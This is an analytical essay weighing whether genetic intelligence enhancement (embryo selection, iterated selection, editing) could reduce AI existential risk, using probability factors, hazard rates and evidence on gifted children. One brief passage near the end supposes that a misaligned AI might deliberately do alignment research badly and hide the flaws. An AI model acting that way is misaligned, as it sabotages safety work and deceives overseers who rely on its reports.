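How far to lower c depends on whether researchers of ordinary ability can make steady progress on alignment. If they can, four more decades should help a great deal. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen think such researchers are getting almost nowhere, and this belief is central to the case for enhancement. If they are right, the extra time lowers c much less.

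Some of the remaining risk may also be impossible to reduce. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, an older survey sent to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, allowed for this by asking separately about the risk from doing too little technical safety research and the total risk from misaligned AI. A respondent who thought that even an enormous research effort might fail could give a lower answer to the first question.

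Suppose that AGI arrives in the window in 100 worlds, and that 40 of them would end in catastrophe if nobody worked on safety. Ordinary researchers and governments save 20 of the 40. Of the remaining 20, 8 are beyond help, and enhanced people save 4 of the other 12. Leaving aside any harm enhanced people do, c is 20 out of 100, or 0.2, and m is 4 out of 20, also 0.2, so they avert catastrophe in 4 percent of the worlds. A forecaster who starts from the original 40 and keeps m at 0.2 gets 8 percent, because she credits enhanced people with rescues that others would have made. If she starts from the 12 worlds that could still be saved, she must raise m to one third, because an m of 0.2 already accounts for the 8 that could not.

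## Whether enhancement would work and arrive in time

Whether enhanced people would be available in time depends on two factors, s and W. The first, s, is the chance that the programme gains its ten years, which depends mostly on biology. W depends on when AGI arrives. Reasonable people might put s anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6, a twelvefold range, but their disagreements about AGI can change W many thousandfold.

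### What parents gain by choosing among embryos

The average gain in IQ from embryo selection is the product of three numbers:

**gain = lead × accuracy × spread**

The lead is how far the highest-scoring of *n* embryos is above the batch average, in standard deviations of the predicted score. With ten embryos, it averages 1.54. The accuracy is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings, which equals the square root of the share of IQ variance among siblings that the score explains. The spread is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings, which is about 10.6 points, compared with 15 in the whole population, because siblings resemble one another.

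If a score explains 19 percent of the differences among siblings, its accuracy is 0.44. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then gain 1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6, or about 7.2 points.

The accuracy has to be measured by comparing siblings, because a score can predict IQ among strangers for reasons that don't help in choosing an embryo. If prosperous families tend to carry certain genetic variants and also send their children to good schools, those variants will predict IQ partly because of the schools. That doesn't help a couple choose between their embryos, which would all grow up in the same family. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, gives the same warning about disease risk and adds that nobody has fully tested such scores in embryos.

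Extra embryos help little. The lead is 1.16 for five embryos, about what a typical IVF cycle yields, and it rises only to 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that a thousand embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain from ten. Their approximation underestimates the gain from very large batches, and the true ratio is about 2.1.

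Embryo selection raises IQ more when the genetic score predicts IQ better. Karavani and colleagues simulated the embryos of 500 couples, using the genomes of young Greek men whose cognitive ability other researchers had tested. The best score at the time explained about 4 percent of the variation in IQ, and choosing from ten embryos gained about 3 points. The gain is proportional to the square root of the variation explained, so a score that explained four times as much would double the gain.

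### The 14 points that Nucleus advertises

Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus Genomics, said his company's new model could "optimise" an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points, according to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026). Radar Digital explains that the company's figure of 14.3 points is the expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who chose without the test would get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one, so the expected gain from testing is smaller. Nucleus puts the advantage over an average embryo at about 7.2 points, which is what the formula gives for a score that explains 19 percent of sibling differences.

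Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, cites an outside analysis that put the advantage closer to 5 points. The computational biologist Lior Pachter objects to a different Nucleus figure, a gap of 10.8 points between the best and worst of five embryos. He says it depends on assuming that people do not choose partners who resemble them genetically. He argues that this assumption is false for cognitive traits and contradicts the scientific paper behind the calculation. When partners are genetically similar, their embryos differ less, so choosing among them gains less. Karavani and colleagues made the same assumption and so called their results an upper bound. They found that using real couples made no difference, but they could check this only for height.

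*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay that predates the Nucleus model, estimates that selecting among ten embryos could raise IQ by at most about 6 points. It relies on a large study of siblings in which common genetic variants explained at most 14 percent of differences in IQ. Nucleus's 19 percent is above that limit. The company may have found variation that the study missed, or its own test, on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, may have overestimated the model's accuracy. Aporia's *a new polygenic score for intelligence* gives the accuracy of a score from a rival company, Herasight, as about 0.36 among siblings, which implies a gain of 5.9 points, just below the essay's maximum.

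Estimates of the most that embryo selection could raise intelligence have fallen over the years. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern calculated an upper bound of 9 IQ points in 2016, assuming that common genetic variants explain a third of the variation in intelligence scores. He took that share from studies of unrelated people, where family background can inflate it.

All these figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, but often it doesn't. *PEStimate*, a tool that predicts the results of screening embryos for disease, is the first to include failed implantation, and it shows that earlier models overstated the benefit. The same correction applies to IQ. If each embryo has a 50% chance of becoming a baby and the parents try them in order of rank until one does, the average lead from ten embryos falls from 1.54 standard deviations to about 1.12, and Nucleus's 7.2 points fall to 5.2.

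The result for an individual child may be far from the average. Karavani and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which a genetic score and the parents' IQs together capture everything genes contribute. With average parents and ten embryos, the chosen child has an expected IQ of about 106, a 95 percent chance of falling between 88 and 125, and about a one in four chance of being below the population average. They also looked at 28 large families with adult children, and in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

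The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has warned that this kind of embryo selection is moving too fast on too little evidence. The National Advertising Division, an advertising watchdog, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. Nobody has yet followed a group of children selected this way to see how they turn out.

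Uncertainty about any one child matters much less to the argument about AI than to parents, because the argument depends on a large number of exceptional people. Komando says that IVF accounts for about 2 in every 100 American babies, or roughly 72,000 a year. About one person in 30,000 has an IQ of 160 or more, so a normal year's IVF babies would include about two. If every IVF baby gained 7 points, about 15 would reach 160, compared with about 110 born each year in the rest of the country without enhancement. A gain of 30 points would raise the IVF figure to about 1,600 a year, and a gain of 50 points would raise it to about 18,000.

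### What strong enhancement still needs

Better prediction cannot produce gains that large. If genes account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in IQ, the range that Karavani and colleagues consider, even a perfect genetic predictor would add only 13 to 15 points when parents choose among ten embryos. With a predictor as accurate as Nucleus says its own is, parents would have to choose from more than ten billion embryos to gain 30 points in one round of selection.

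Repeated selection avoids this by keeping the batches small and adding up the gains. A laboratory would take stem cells from the best embryo in one batch, turn them into eggs or sperm, combine these with cells from the best embryo in another batch, and select again. Each round reshuffles the genes and creates new differences to choose from. Five rounds of 7 points each would add up to 35. The real total would probably be lower, because selection gradually uses up the variation and reshuffling separates the markers used in the score from the nearby genes that affect the brain.

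The effect of any flaw in the score would also grow with each round. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* describes an odd result from a British study of cognitive ability. Genetic variants associated with higher ability in people who carried them tended to be associated with lower ability in people whose parents carried them. The essay takes this as a sign that researchers do not yet understand what the scores measure, and does not conclude that the same gene has opposite effects in parent and child. A parent choosing once among ten embryos risks little by trusting such a score, but five rounds of selection would push embryos far outside the range of people on whom anyone has tested it.

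Repeated selection depends on in vitro gametogenesis, the making of eggs or sperm from other body cells. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes the technique as a priority because it would give parents more embryos to choose from. For strong enhancement, having more embryos matters less than being able to produce several generations in the lab without waiting for each one to grow up and have children.

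Benson-Tilsen still regards the chemical marks on the genes, rather than the scores, as the main obstacle. In *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025), written under the name TsviBT, he argues that several routes could plausibly become feasible within two decades and cost much less than a Manhattan Project. He also cautions that small feats of biotechnology can be much harder than they look, though he thinks big ones can be much easier.

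Editing could in principle skip the repeated rounds, but it requires more knowledge than selection does. A score can predict a trait using a variant that has no effect itself but is usually inherited with a useful one. Changing the first variant would achieve nothing, so an editor has to know which one is the cause.

The number of edits is another difficulty, since thousands of variants each have a small effect on intelligence. If each edit added a fifth of a point, a gain of 30 points would take 150 edits. If each edit also had a 1 percent chance of doing serious damage, only 22 percent of the cells would avoid it. A laboratory could edit stem cells in a dish, check them and throw away the damaged ones. But a baby grown from the remaining cells would need the right chemical marks, an obstacle that repeated selection also faces.

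By 2026, researchers were editing human embryos, though for much more modest purposes than enhancement. In June, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. In September, Stein (2026) described in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* a New York company, Origin Genomics, that was testing its methods on cells and hoped to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Correcting one known fault is much simpler than making 150 small improvements, but the work would show how often editing damages an embryo.

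Benson-Tilsen finds the medical interest encouraging because preventing disease and raising intelligence require nearly the same technology. Many more parents want healthy children than brilliant ones, so money and talent should keep coming. But this does not necessarily raise s, because the more clinics and medical researchers would do anyway, the harder it is for donors worried about AI to add a whole decade.

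### How the wait shrinks W

The year-40 date is not especially pessimistic. If the technique took 20 years to develop and the children took another 15 to 25 to grow up, they would start contributing between years 35 and 45. Whether they would be in time depends on W, which is easier to understand when split in two:

W = (1 − *h*)⁴⁰ × [1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁰]

Here *h* is the hazard rate. The part before the brackets is the chance that the world reaches year 40 without AGI, and the part inside them is the chance that AGI then arrives within ten years. At a 5 percent hazard rate, these are 12.9 percent and 40 percent, so W is 5.2 percent. At a 20 percent rate, the second chance rises to 89 percent, but the first falls to 1 in 7,500.

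| Hazard rate | Chance of no AGI by year 40 | W | Product (W × 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 12.9% | 5.2% | 1 in 650 |
| 10% a year | 1.5% | 0.96% | 1 in 3,500 |
| 20% a year | 1 in 7,500 | 0.012% | 1 in 280,000 |
| 30% a year | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.00006% | 1 in 54 million |

Benson-Tilsen does this calculation for hazard rates of 5 and 10 percent. He calls 10 percent extremely aggressive, and is reassured that W is still about 1 percent at that rate. Most of the surveys and individual forecasts do imply rates below 10 percent. But someone who expects AGI in about three years is assuming a rate near 20 percent, which would make the programme almost worthless.

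Raising the hazard rate from 5 to 30 percent makes the product about 83,000 times smaller, and more favorable values for the other probabilities cannot offset this. If c, s and m were all 1, meaning certain catastrophe without enhancement, certain success in the laboratory and certain rescue afterwards, the product would be only 33 times larger.

His calculation assumes that the world is safe as soon as enhancement arrives. His 2022 model, which allows for decades of research first, is even more sensitive to the hazard rate. Raising the rate from 5 to 20 percent cuts the value of its ten-year head start from 3.2 percentage points to 0.003, or about 1 chance in 36,000.

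The calculation also assumes a constant hazard rate, so the smallest numbers in the table apply only to someone who is certain that the rate is high. Anyone unsure of the rate has to average W over all the rates she considers possible.

*The benefit of intervening sooner* also assumes that the plan's progress is independent of when AGI arrives. AI that falls short of AGI could speed up stem-cell research, in which case the worlds with the fastest AI progress would also get enhancement sooner. The gain would be limited, because the children would still need time to grow up. Even if the technique worked today, AGI would have to be at least 15 to 20 years away, and at a 20 percent annual hazard rate the chance of that is between 1 and 4 percent. Benson-Tilsen himself says that genetic enhancement of children is almost totally useless if AGI comes within 15 years.

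### Enhancing adults instead

Suppose a method that worked on adults could put enhanced researchers to work in year 15 instead of year 25. At a 20 percent hazard rate,

W = 0.8¹⁵ − 0.8²⁵ = 3.1%,

which is about 265 times the value for years 40 to 50. At a 5 percent rate, bringing the window forward by the same 25 years makes W only 3.6 times larger.

The choice between the two routes therefore depends on the forecast hazard rate. Someone who thinks the rate is 5 percent should prefer the adult programme only if its chance of working and changing the outcome is at least 28 percent of the other programme's. If she thinks it is 20 percent, she should prefer the adult programme even if it is 200 times less likely to succeed.

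Benson-Tilsen accepts this logic and says he would work on adult methods if he thought they could deliver strong enhancement within a couple of decades. He doubts that they can without spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project, mainly because of a lack of data. Researchers can find out which genes raise intelligence by studying people who are already alive, but to test a drug or an implant they have to try it on a volunteer and wait perhaps a year for a single data point. Volunteers also get better at intelligence tests with practice, which can hide the treatment's effect or imitate it. Animals are useful for checking safety, but nobody has a good way to measure the kind of animal intelligence that would carry over to humans.

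Such experiments would be slow, and many would have to run one after another. Increasing the number of electrodes in an implant tenfold might take several years, and strong enhancement might need several such increases. A person whose brain had improved might also need years to develop new ways of thinking before anyone could detect the difference. The adult brain is much less flexible than a child's, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make it difficult to deliver drugs, cells or electrodes.

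Brain surgery for healthy people would also be much harder to sell than better embryo screening. Millions of people have been born through IVF, and better screening would change little for the parents. He leaves out copying a whole brain into a computer, which he believes would work but would take longer than genetic methods and be very dangerous.

The person making these arguments has chosen the other route, and he admits that he could easily be wrong. Slow feedback is still a serious problem, and anyone who hopes for results in year 15 needs an answer to it. If adult methods took until year 30 with the programme and year 40 without it, W would be 0.11 percent at a 20 percent hazard rate. That is nine times as high as for the embryo route but nearly 30 times lower than in the hopeful case.

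### Pausing AI development

A pause would help by removing years in which AGI could arrive. Suppose governments stop all progress toward AGI for 20 years and the hazard rate is 20 percent the rest of the time. By year 40 the world has been at risk for only 20 years, and by year 50 for 30, so

W = 0.8²⁰ − 0.8³⁰ = 1.0%.

This is 87 times the value without a pause. The pause can begin at any time, as long as it ends by year 40, because only the number of years at risk matters. It also has to stop secret projects. If they kept the hazard rate at 2 percent during the pause, W would be 0.7 percent.

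The 1.0 percent applies only if there is a pause, so a forecaster has to multiply it by the chance of getting one. If that chance is 10 percent, worlds with a pause contribute 0.10 percent to W and worlds without one add 0.01 percent. With the other factors unchanged, the product is about 1 in 29,000. The product might well be lower, because 20 extra years would also help ordinary researchers and leave less for enhanced people to do.

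Benson-Tilsen notes that if enhancement is the only long-term solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making the pause a year longer. Either change removes one year of risk before enhancement arrives, so if the chance of AGI is 20 percent a year, the world becomes 1.25 times as likely to reach enhancement without AGI. A donor could therefore compare the cost of lengthening the pause by a year through lobbying with the cost of bringing enhancement forward by a year through research.

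As the pause gets longer, W rises steeply and then falls. At the same hazard rate, a 30-year pause starting now gives a W of 9.6 percent. A 40-year pause gives 89 percent, because the enhanced adults start work just as the danger returns. With a 50-year pause, W is zero, because enhanced people would be available by then even without the programme.

Combining a pause with an adult method also gives a high value. If the pause starts now and lasts 20 years, and the programme has enhanced adults ready in year 15 instead of year 25, AGI could arrive before year 25 only in the last five years. The chance that it arrives in those years is 67 percent. Anyone who uses that figure has to multiply it by the chance of the pause, and s has to reflect how unlikely an adult method is to be ready in 15 years.

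## Whether smarter people would change the outcome

Enhanced people who arrive in time may still make no difference, or make things worse. The standard example uses 0.2 for m, the chance that they turn catastrophe into survival after subtracting any harm they do. No laboratory result or opinion survey measures this chance, so forecasters have to rely on arguments about what very clever people would do and records of what they have done.

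### How they could help

Benson-Tilsen is now so pessimistic about alignment that he does not know whether enhanced people would be more likely to solve it or to keep the world safe some other way. *HIA and X-risk part 1* suggests that they could help without solving alignment, by making AGI seem less necessary and lowering the morale of the people building it. They would also make society richer, and a richer society could afford to watch AI research more closely and negotiate better treaties. If everyone has access to enhancement, it would also strengthen the majority who do not want AGI against the minority building it.

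Some of that minority might change their minds. Benson-Tilsen points out that someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood can look at the first thousand cases of a new disease and immediately know how frightened to be. He thinks a smarter head of an AI company would see the danger of AGI in the same way. He grants that smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete.

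The argument about motive is less convincing. Companies want AGI partly because they expect it to be cheaper than people and to work without rest, and a generation of geniuses would still need pay and rest.

Some of these routes would also take longer than others. In the standard example, enhanced people would be in their twenties or early thirties for most of the window. Mathematicians often do important work at that age, but few people that young run a government or a large company. Enhanced people could work on alignment from the start, while much of their influence over a ban would come after year 50, too late to count.

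### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also argues that enhancement would help, though he says his argument is not really a proof. He reasons that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and that it is implausible that today's level of intelligence is the safest, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

The argument follows Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006), which is about status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. One of its examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and some with poor service. The survey offered both groups six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 percent of each group preferred the combination they already had, and under 6 percent preferred the other group's.

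The test applies to anyone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad. If she thinks that lowering it would also be bad, she is claiming that the present value is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few points on a curve are such peaks, so she has to explain why this one is. If she can't, we have reason to suspect her of status quo bias.

Someone who fails the test loses a reason to think that m is negative but learns nothing about its size. Bostrom and Ord were also asking whether enhancement would be good overall, and hardly anyone wants people to be less intelligent. The answer is less obvious for AI risk alone. People who could not design computer chips would never build AGI, so the test does not apply to a critic who says that lower intelligence would reduce this risk, even if she would not want to live in such a world.

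Another critic might accept the test and pass it. She could use the explanation in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and that a fast change would disrupt whatever ability they have to control dangerous technology. Bostrom and Ord discuss costs of this kind and reply that they come only once, while the benefits are permanent. That reply is good for costs such as rewriting school curricula, one of their examples, but poor for extinction, which would end the benefits too.

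Bostrom and Ord's second reply is a story. A chemical in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people take a gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, so everyone will gradually become cleverer. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that nobody should object to enhancing people who were never poisoned. But the gain in the story is small, whereas strong enhancement might add 30 or 50 IQ points. They say in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that the people it challenges can meet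 the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked.

### Whether good outcomes need more insight

Benson-Tilsen has a better argument, with a reason why extra intelligence would favour safety. He thinks it is much easier to make an AI that wreaks havoc than one that benefits people. Similarly, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but curing the patient takes someone who knows where to cut and what to do next. People trying to build AGI can also fail repeatedly and learn from each failure, while people trying to align it may get only one attempt. With only one attempt, they would have to do more of their thinking beforehand, so better thinkers should help them more.

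*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) draws on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to make a similar but more cautious case. It leaves enhancement off its list of "robustly positive" actions and suggests, as an alternative, breaking alignment into concrete problems that researchers can solve by trial and error. If that worked, ordinary researchers would get further on their own, and exceptional foresight would matter less.

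Added insight may help alignment less than it helps AI development, even if alignment needs insight more. Benson-Tilsen raises this objection to his own view in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Developers can combine a new training method with many existing designs and data sets, so one good idea soon leads to others and many people can work at once. In alignment, a new idea more often shows why some approach cannot work, and a researcher has to absorb many such results before she knows where to look. Alignment work also requires patience, humility and a habit of finding flaws in one's own reasoning, which depend less on IQ than technical skill does.

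He concludes that alignment gains most from extremely clever people, while AI development also gains from moderately clever ones. If so, the size of the enhancement matters a great deal. If the 72,000 IVF babies in the earlier illustration gained 7 IQ points, about 2,900 more of them would reach 130, but only about a dozen more would reach 160. If they gained 50 points, about 64,000 more would reach 130 and about 18,000 more would reach 160. The small gain adds more than 200 people above 130 for each one above 160, compared with three or four for the large gain. A programme that produced small gains for years before it achieved large ones might therefore do harm at first.

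Enhancement could also do harm by speeding up all research equally. Suppose that at the present pace a lasting ban on AGI is 30 years away, AGI is 40 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. The ban comes first. If enhanced people double the pace of all research, AGI is 20 years away and alignment 30. The ban depends on politics and still takes 30 years, so AGI now arrives before both the ban and the solution to alignment. Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to expect a ban to speed up less than research. A ban requires many people to understand the danger and change their minds, and most of those people were born too early to be enhanced.

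### What very able children went on to do

The best long-term evidence on extreme ability comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in 1971. It follows more than 5,000 people in five groups, four of which took the SAT at around age 12 or 13 (Wai and Brown, 2021, *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*). The SAT is meant for students about to leave high school; a test meant for 13-year-olds would be too easy to separate the very able from the extremely able.

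Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, divided more than 2,300 of these children, all in the top 1 percent for ability, into quarters by score and compared their achievements more than 25 years later. The top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published research, obtained a patent or reached a high income, though even the bottom quarter far outdid the general population. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold above which more ability stops helping.

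The study also included 320 children who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, most with estimated IQs of 160 or more. Of these, 44 percent earned doctorates and 15 percent obtained patents, compared with under 2 percent and about 1 percent of the population. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* checked whether that group was unusual by following 259 equally able children whom Duke University had identified. By age 40, 37 percent of them had doctorates and 9 percent held patents.

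School competitions predict success at a still higher level. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) compared the medallists of five international science Olympiads with the winners of 126 major scientific awards. About one in 50 gold medallists from the mathematics Olympiad had won one of these awards, 40 times the rate for MIT undergraduates.

These results seem to conflict with *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (2025), but both can be true. Güllich, Barth and colleagues reviewed data on 34,839 top adult performers in science, music, sport and chess, and found that the best children and the best adults are mostly different people. For instance, the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the later top ten adults are nearly 90 percent different. Similarly, Olympiad medallists are only 5 percent of the prizewinners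 that Agarwal and colleagues counted, yet they are ten times as likely to win a prize as graduates of the world's top ten universities. This success rate matters more for enhancement, because the aim is to produce more such people, not to spot them early.

Training enhanced children in alignment from an early age may not be the best way to prepare them. In their review, Güllich and colleagues found that world-class adults had usually practised several disciplines when young and had progressed more slowly at first in their main one than people who ended up just below them. Enhanced researchers might therefore need longer to reach their best than von Neumann's example suggests.

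None of these studies can supply a value for m. They compare people who already differed in ability, and often in schooling and family too, whereas enhancement would raise ability deliberately. In the general population, ability is only weakly linked to creative achievement in science. Wai and Brown cite a correlation of 0.19, so ability accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation, though most of the underlying studies relied on self-reported achievements. Some rewards are also limited in number, so doubling the number of brilliant mathematicians would not double the number of Fields Medals.

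More importantly, scientists win prizes in fields where experiments and colleagues expose their mistakes. Nobody has measured whether ability helps with a problem that allows only one attempt, which is how Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen see alignment. Very able people also choose a wide range of careers. The high achievers in the SMPY and Duke groups include a producer of 500 musical productions and a professional poker player who earns more than $100,000 a year.

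A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that 11 million people, later revised to 7.5 million, have an IQ above 145, and observed that almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. The commenter inferred that intelligence does little to improve "strategic competence", the ability to see which problems matter most. Another possible explanation is that few institutions pay people to work on this problem. If so, enhanced people would face the same incentives.

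### How enhancement could backfire

AI companies do pay, and they attract the kind of people enhancement would produce. Agarwal and colleagues note that three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, had competed in science Olympiads.

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes AI research that scales up proven ideas from research that looks for new ones. He expects enhancement to speed up the search for new ideas more, because that work depends on exceptional thinking. Governments would also find that search harder to stop, since people can do it on ordinary computers. Scaling up proven ideas needs less brilliance but offers more money and status, so it would still attract enhanced people, as it attracts clever people now despite many warnings.

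In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he replies that it may take smarter people to fix a society that sends its smartest people to build AGI. That may be true in the long run, but AI companies could hire enhanced graduates long before anyone reformed society. He also doubts that some critics are sincere, because anyone who really believed that society turns intelligence to bad ends ought to be working on that problem, but their sincerity doesn't affect whether they are right.

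Enhancement could also cause conflict. If countries quarrelled over who may use it, they would have less attention and goodwill left for an agreement on AI. A government that feared being overtaken by a rival's enhanced population might hurry to build AGI first. Benson-Tilsen proposes giving everyone access, so that no small group gains an advantage. This would help least at the beginning, when the technique is expensive and few people are enhanced. He worries that those few might form a close community whose members make the same mistakes, and that the rest of society might trust them too much to notice.

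The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), warn that science gives ever smaller groups the power to do enormous harm, while human morality has not kept pace. They think raising intelligence alone would speed this up, so they want research into improving moral character as well. *HIA and X-risk part 2* makes a similar point about a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child gained an adult's self-control too. Benson-Tilsen replies that good judgement is a difficult intellectual task and that even good values depend partly on understanding, which is more reassuring about careless people than about malicious ones.

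Persson and Savulescu agree with Benson-Tilsen that harming is easier than helping, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Who is right about AI depends on whether ordinary people can already build a dangerous AGI. If they can, enhanced people add little to the danger and may add a lot to the defence. If AGI still requires several deep new ideas, enhanced people might supply them. Benson-Tilsen believes those ideas are still needed, which is partly why he expects AGI to take long enough for enhancement to matter. This belief therefore raises W but also lowers m.

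### Subtracting the harm

Suppose that enhanced people would rescue 35 percent of the worlds heading for catastrophe and cause a catastrophe in 15 percent of the others. With c at 0.5,

m = 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2.

Modest changes can eliminate this benefit. If the chance of rescue is 10 percentage points lower and the chance of harm 10 points higher, m is zero. If the chance of harm rises by another 5 points, m is −0.05 and the programme makes catastrophe more likely.

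A lower value of c has the same effect. With chances of 0.35 and 0.15, m falls to zero when c is 0.3. Two forecasters can agree that m is 0.2 when c is 0.5 and still disagree about whether it is positive or negative at a lower c. If c is 25 percent, the summit survey's median, chances of 0.35 and 0.15 give an m of −0.1, while chances of 0.25 and 0.05 give +0.1.

A forecaster may also be unsure which of the two chances is larger. If she thinks m is 60 percent likely to be 0.2 and 40 percent likely to be −0.2, she should use the expected value, 0.04, which is a fifth of the value in the standard example. Someone who maximises expected value would still prefer the programme to doing nothing if it were free, but someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes might reject it.

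### When AI does much of the research

By the time enhanced people grow up, AI may be doing much of the work they were meant to do. METR guesses that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

The larger AI's share of the research, the less enhanced people can speed it up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with AI leading 25 days of the work and people leading 75. If enhanced people did their part five times as fast, the project would take 40 days. If AI led 95 of the 100 days, the same speedup would shorten the project only to 96 days.

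However, the programme matters only if AGI has not arrived by year 40. If AI's share of research grew quickly and without interruption, AGI would probably arrive long before then. So in the worlds where the programme matters, something has slowed AI down, such as a pause or an obstacle nobody has overcome, and people are still better than AI at some important intellectual work.

People may not be able to trust AI to do some of that work. An AI with goals its makers never intended might do alignment research badly on purpose and hide the flaws.

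This supports the advocates' wish for human minds that people can trust, especially if AI's work becomes too difficult for ordinary researchers to check. But it does not show that those minds have to be enhanced, because ordinary researchers may be good enough if checking alignment research turns out to be much easier than producing it. Enhanced people would also need checking, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that others might find it harder to tell when enhanced people were mistaken or lying.

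Automation could therefore push m in either direction. If AI did most of the work of making AI more capable, additional clever recruits would add little, and the chance of harm might fall from 0.15 to 0.05. If people still could not trust AI with safety research, the chance of rescue might stay at 0.35, which would raise m to 0.3. But if AI did safety research well, enhanced people might rescue only 10 percent of the worlds still heading for catastrophe. With the chance of harm at 0.05 and c at 0.5, m would be 0.05, and c would probably be lower because fewer worlds would need rescuing.

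## Multiplying the factors correctly

A forecaster with a fair estimate of every factor can still get a product many times too small or too large if she overlooks how the factors depend on one another or uses the wrong kind of average for a factor she is unsure about.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The usual example of multiplying probabilities and getting too small a product is Nate Silver's estimate that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the race into six stages and gave Trump at best an even chance at each, and six halves multiply to 1.6 percent. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's reasoning he then had a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction market prices implied 74 percent.

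Yudkowsky called this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy and found three faults in it. When forecasters judge a later stage, they forget to assume that the earlier ones went well. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, so anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can keep adding stages. He thought Silver's main mistake was probably the first, because Silver had pictured the Trump of 2015 at every stage. A Trump who had already won four times would have to be a stronger candidate than Silver supposed.

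A simple model shows how much this can matter. Say there was a 20 percent chance that Trump had deep support and would pass each stage 90 percent of the time, and an 80 percent chance that his support was shallow and he would pass each stage 40 percent of the time. Judged in advance, his chance at any one stage is exactly 50 percent. His chance of passing all six is

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 11%,

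or seven times Silver's figure. Once he has passed four stages, his support is very probably deep, and his chance of passing the last two is 72 percent, close to what the markets implied. Other inputs would fit less neatly, but whenever a forecaster is unsure how strong a candidate is, early wins should raise her estimate of later ones.

Silver later said that the 2 percent was his subjective odds, not the output of a statistical model. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that Silver didn't build a model because the modern nomination process began only in 1972 and the data since then are patchy. Forecasters of strong enhancement have no earlier cases on which to base a model.

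Avoiding extreme probabilities distorts the result more as the chain gets longer. Ten stages at 50 percent each multiply to 0.1 percent, while ten at 80 percent multiply to 11 percent. Few people could say with confidence whether a stage in a new technology's development has a 50 or an 80 percent chance of success, yet using one figure rather than the other for all ten stages changes the answer more than a hundredfold.

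The same habit can also make a product too large. If the true value of m is 0.01, a forecaster who uses 0.1 because anything lower seems arrogant will overstate the benefit tenfold. The standard example has only four factors, and she can calculate W from a hazard rate, so this error may be a bigger danger for her than having too many stages.

### Whether breaking a forecast into steps helps

The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and it remains true even when people use it badly. If the product is wrong, either an input is wrong or the forecaster has treated an optional step as necessary. Yudkowsky, however, advises against using the method at all.

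His harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people when they die in the hope that later technology can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other route to revival worth counting. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had chosen the probability at which he would sign up before making the estimate. He conceded that his first attempt had so many catch-all categories that it gave cryonics a 75 percent chance of failing for "other reasons".

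A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised a more difficult problem. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that a customer would be frozen, and stay frozen, without mishap. If that did happen, one possible explanation is that cryonics had become large and successful. Somebody would then be more likely to work out how to revive people, so most of the later probabilities should be higher. Kaufman had tried to allow for such effects, but he agrees that it is very hard to reason as though an imagined surprise had really happened.

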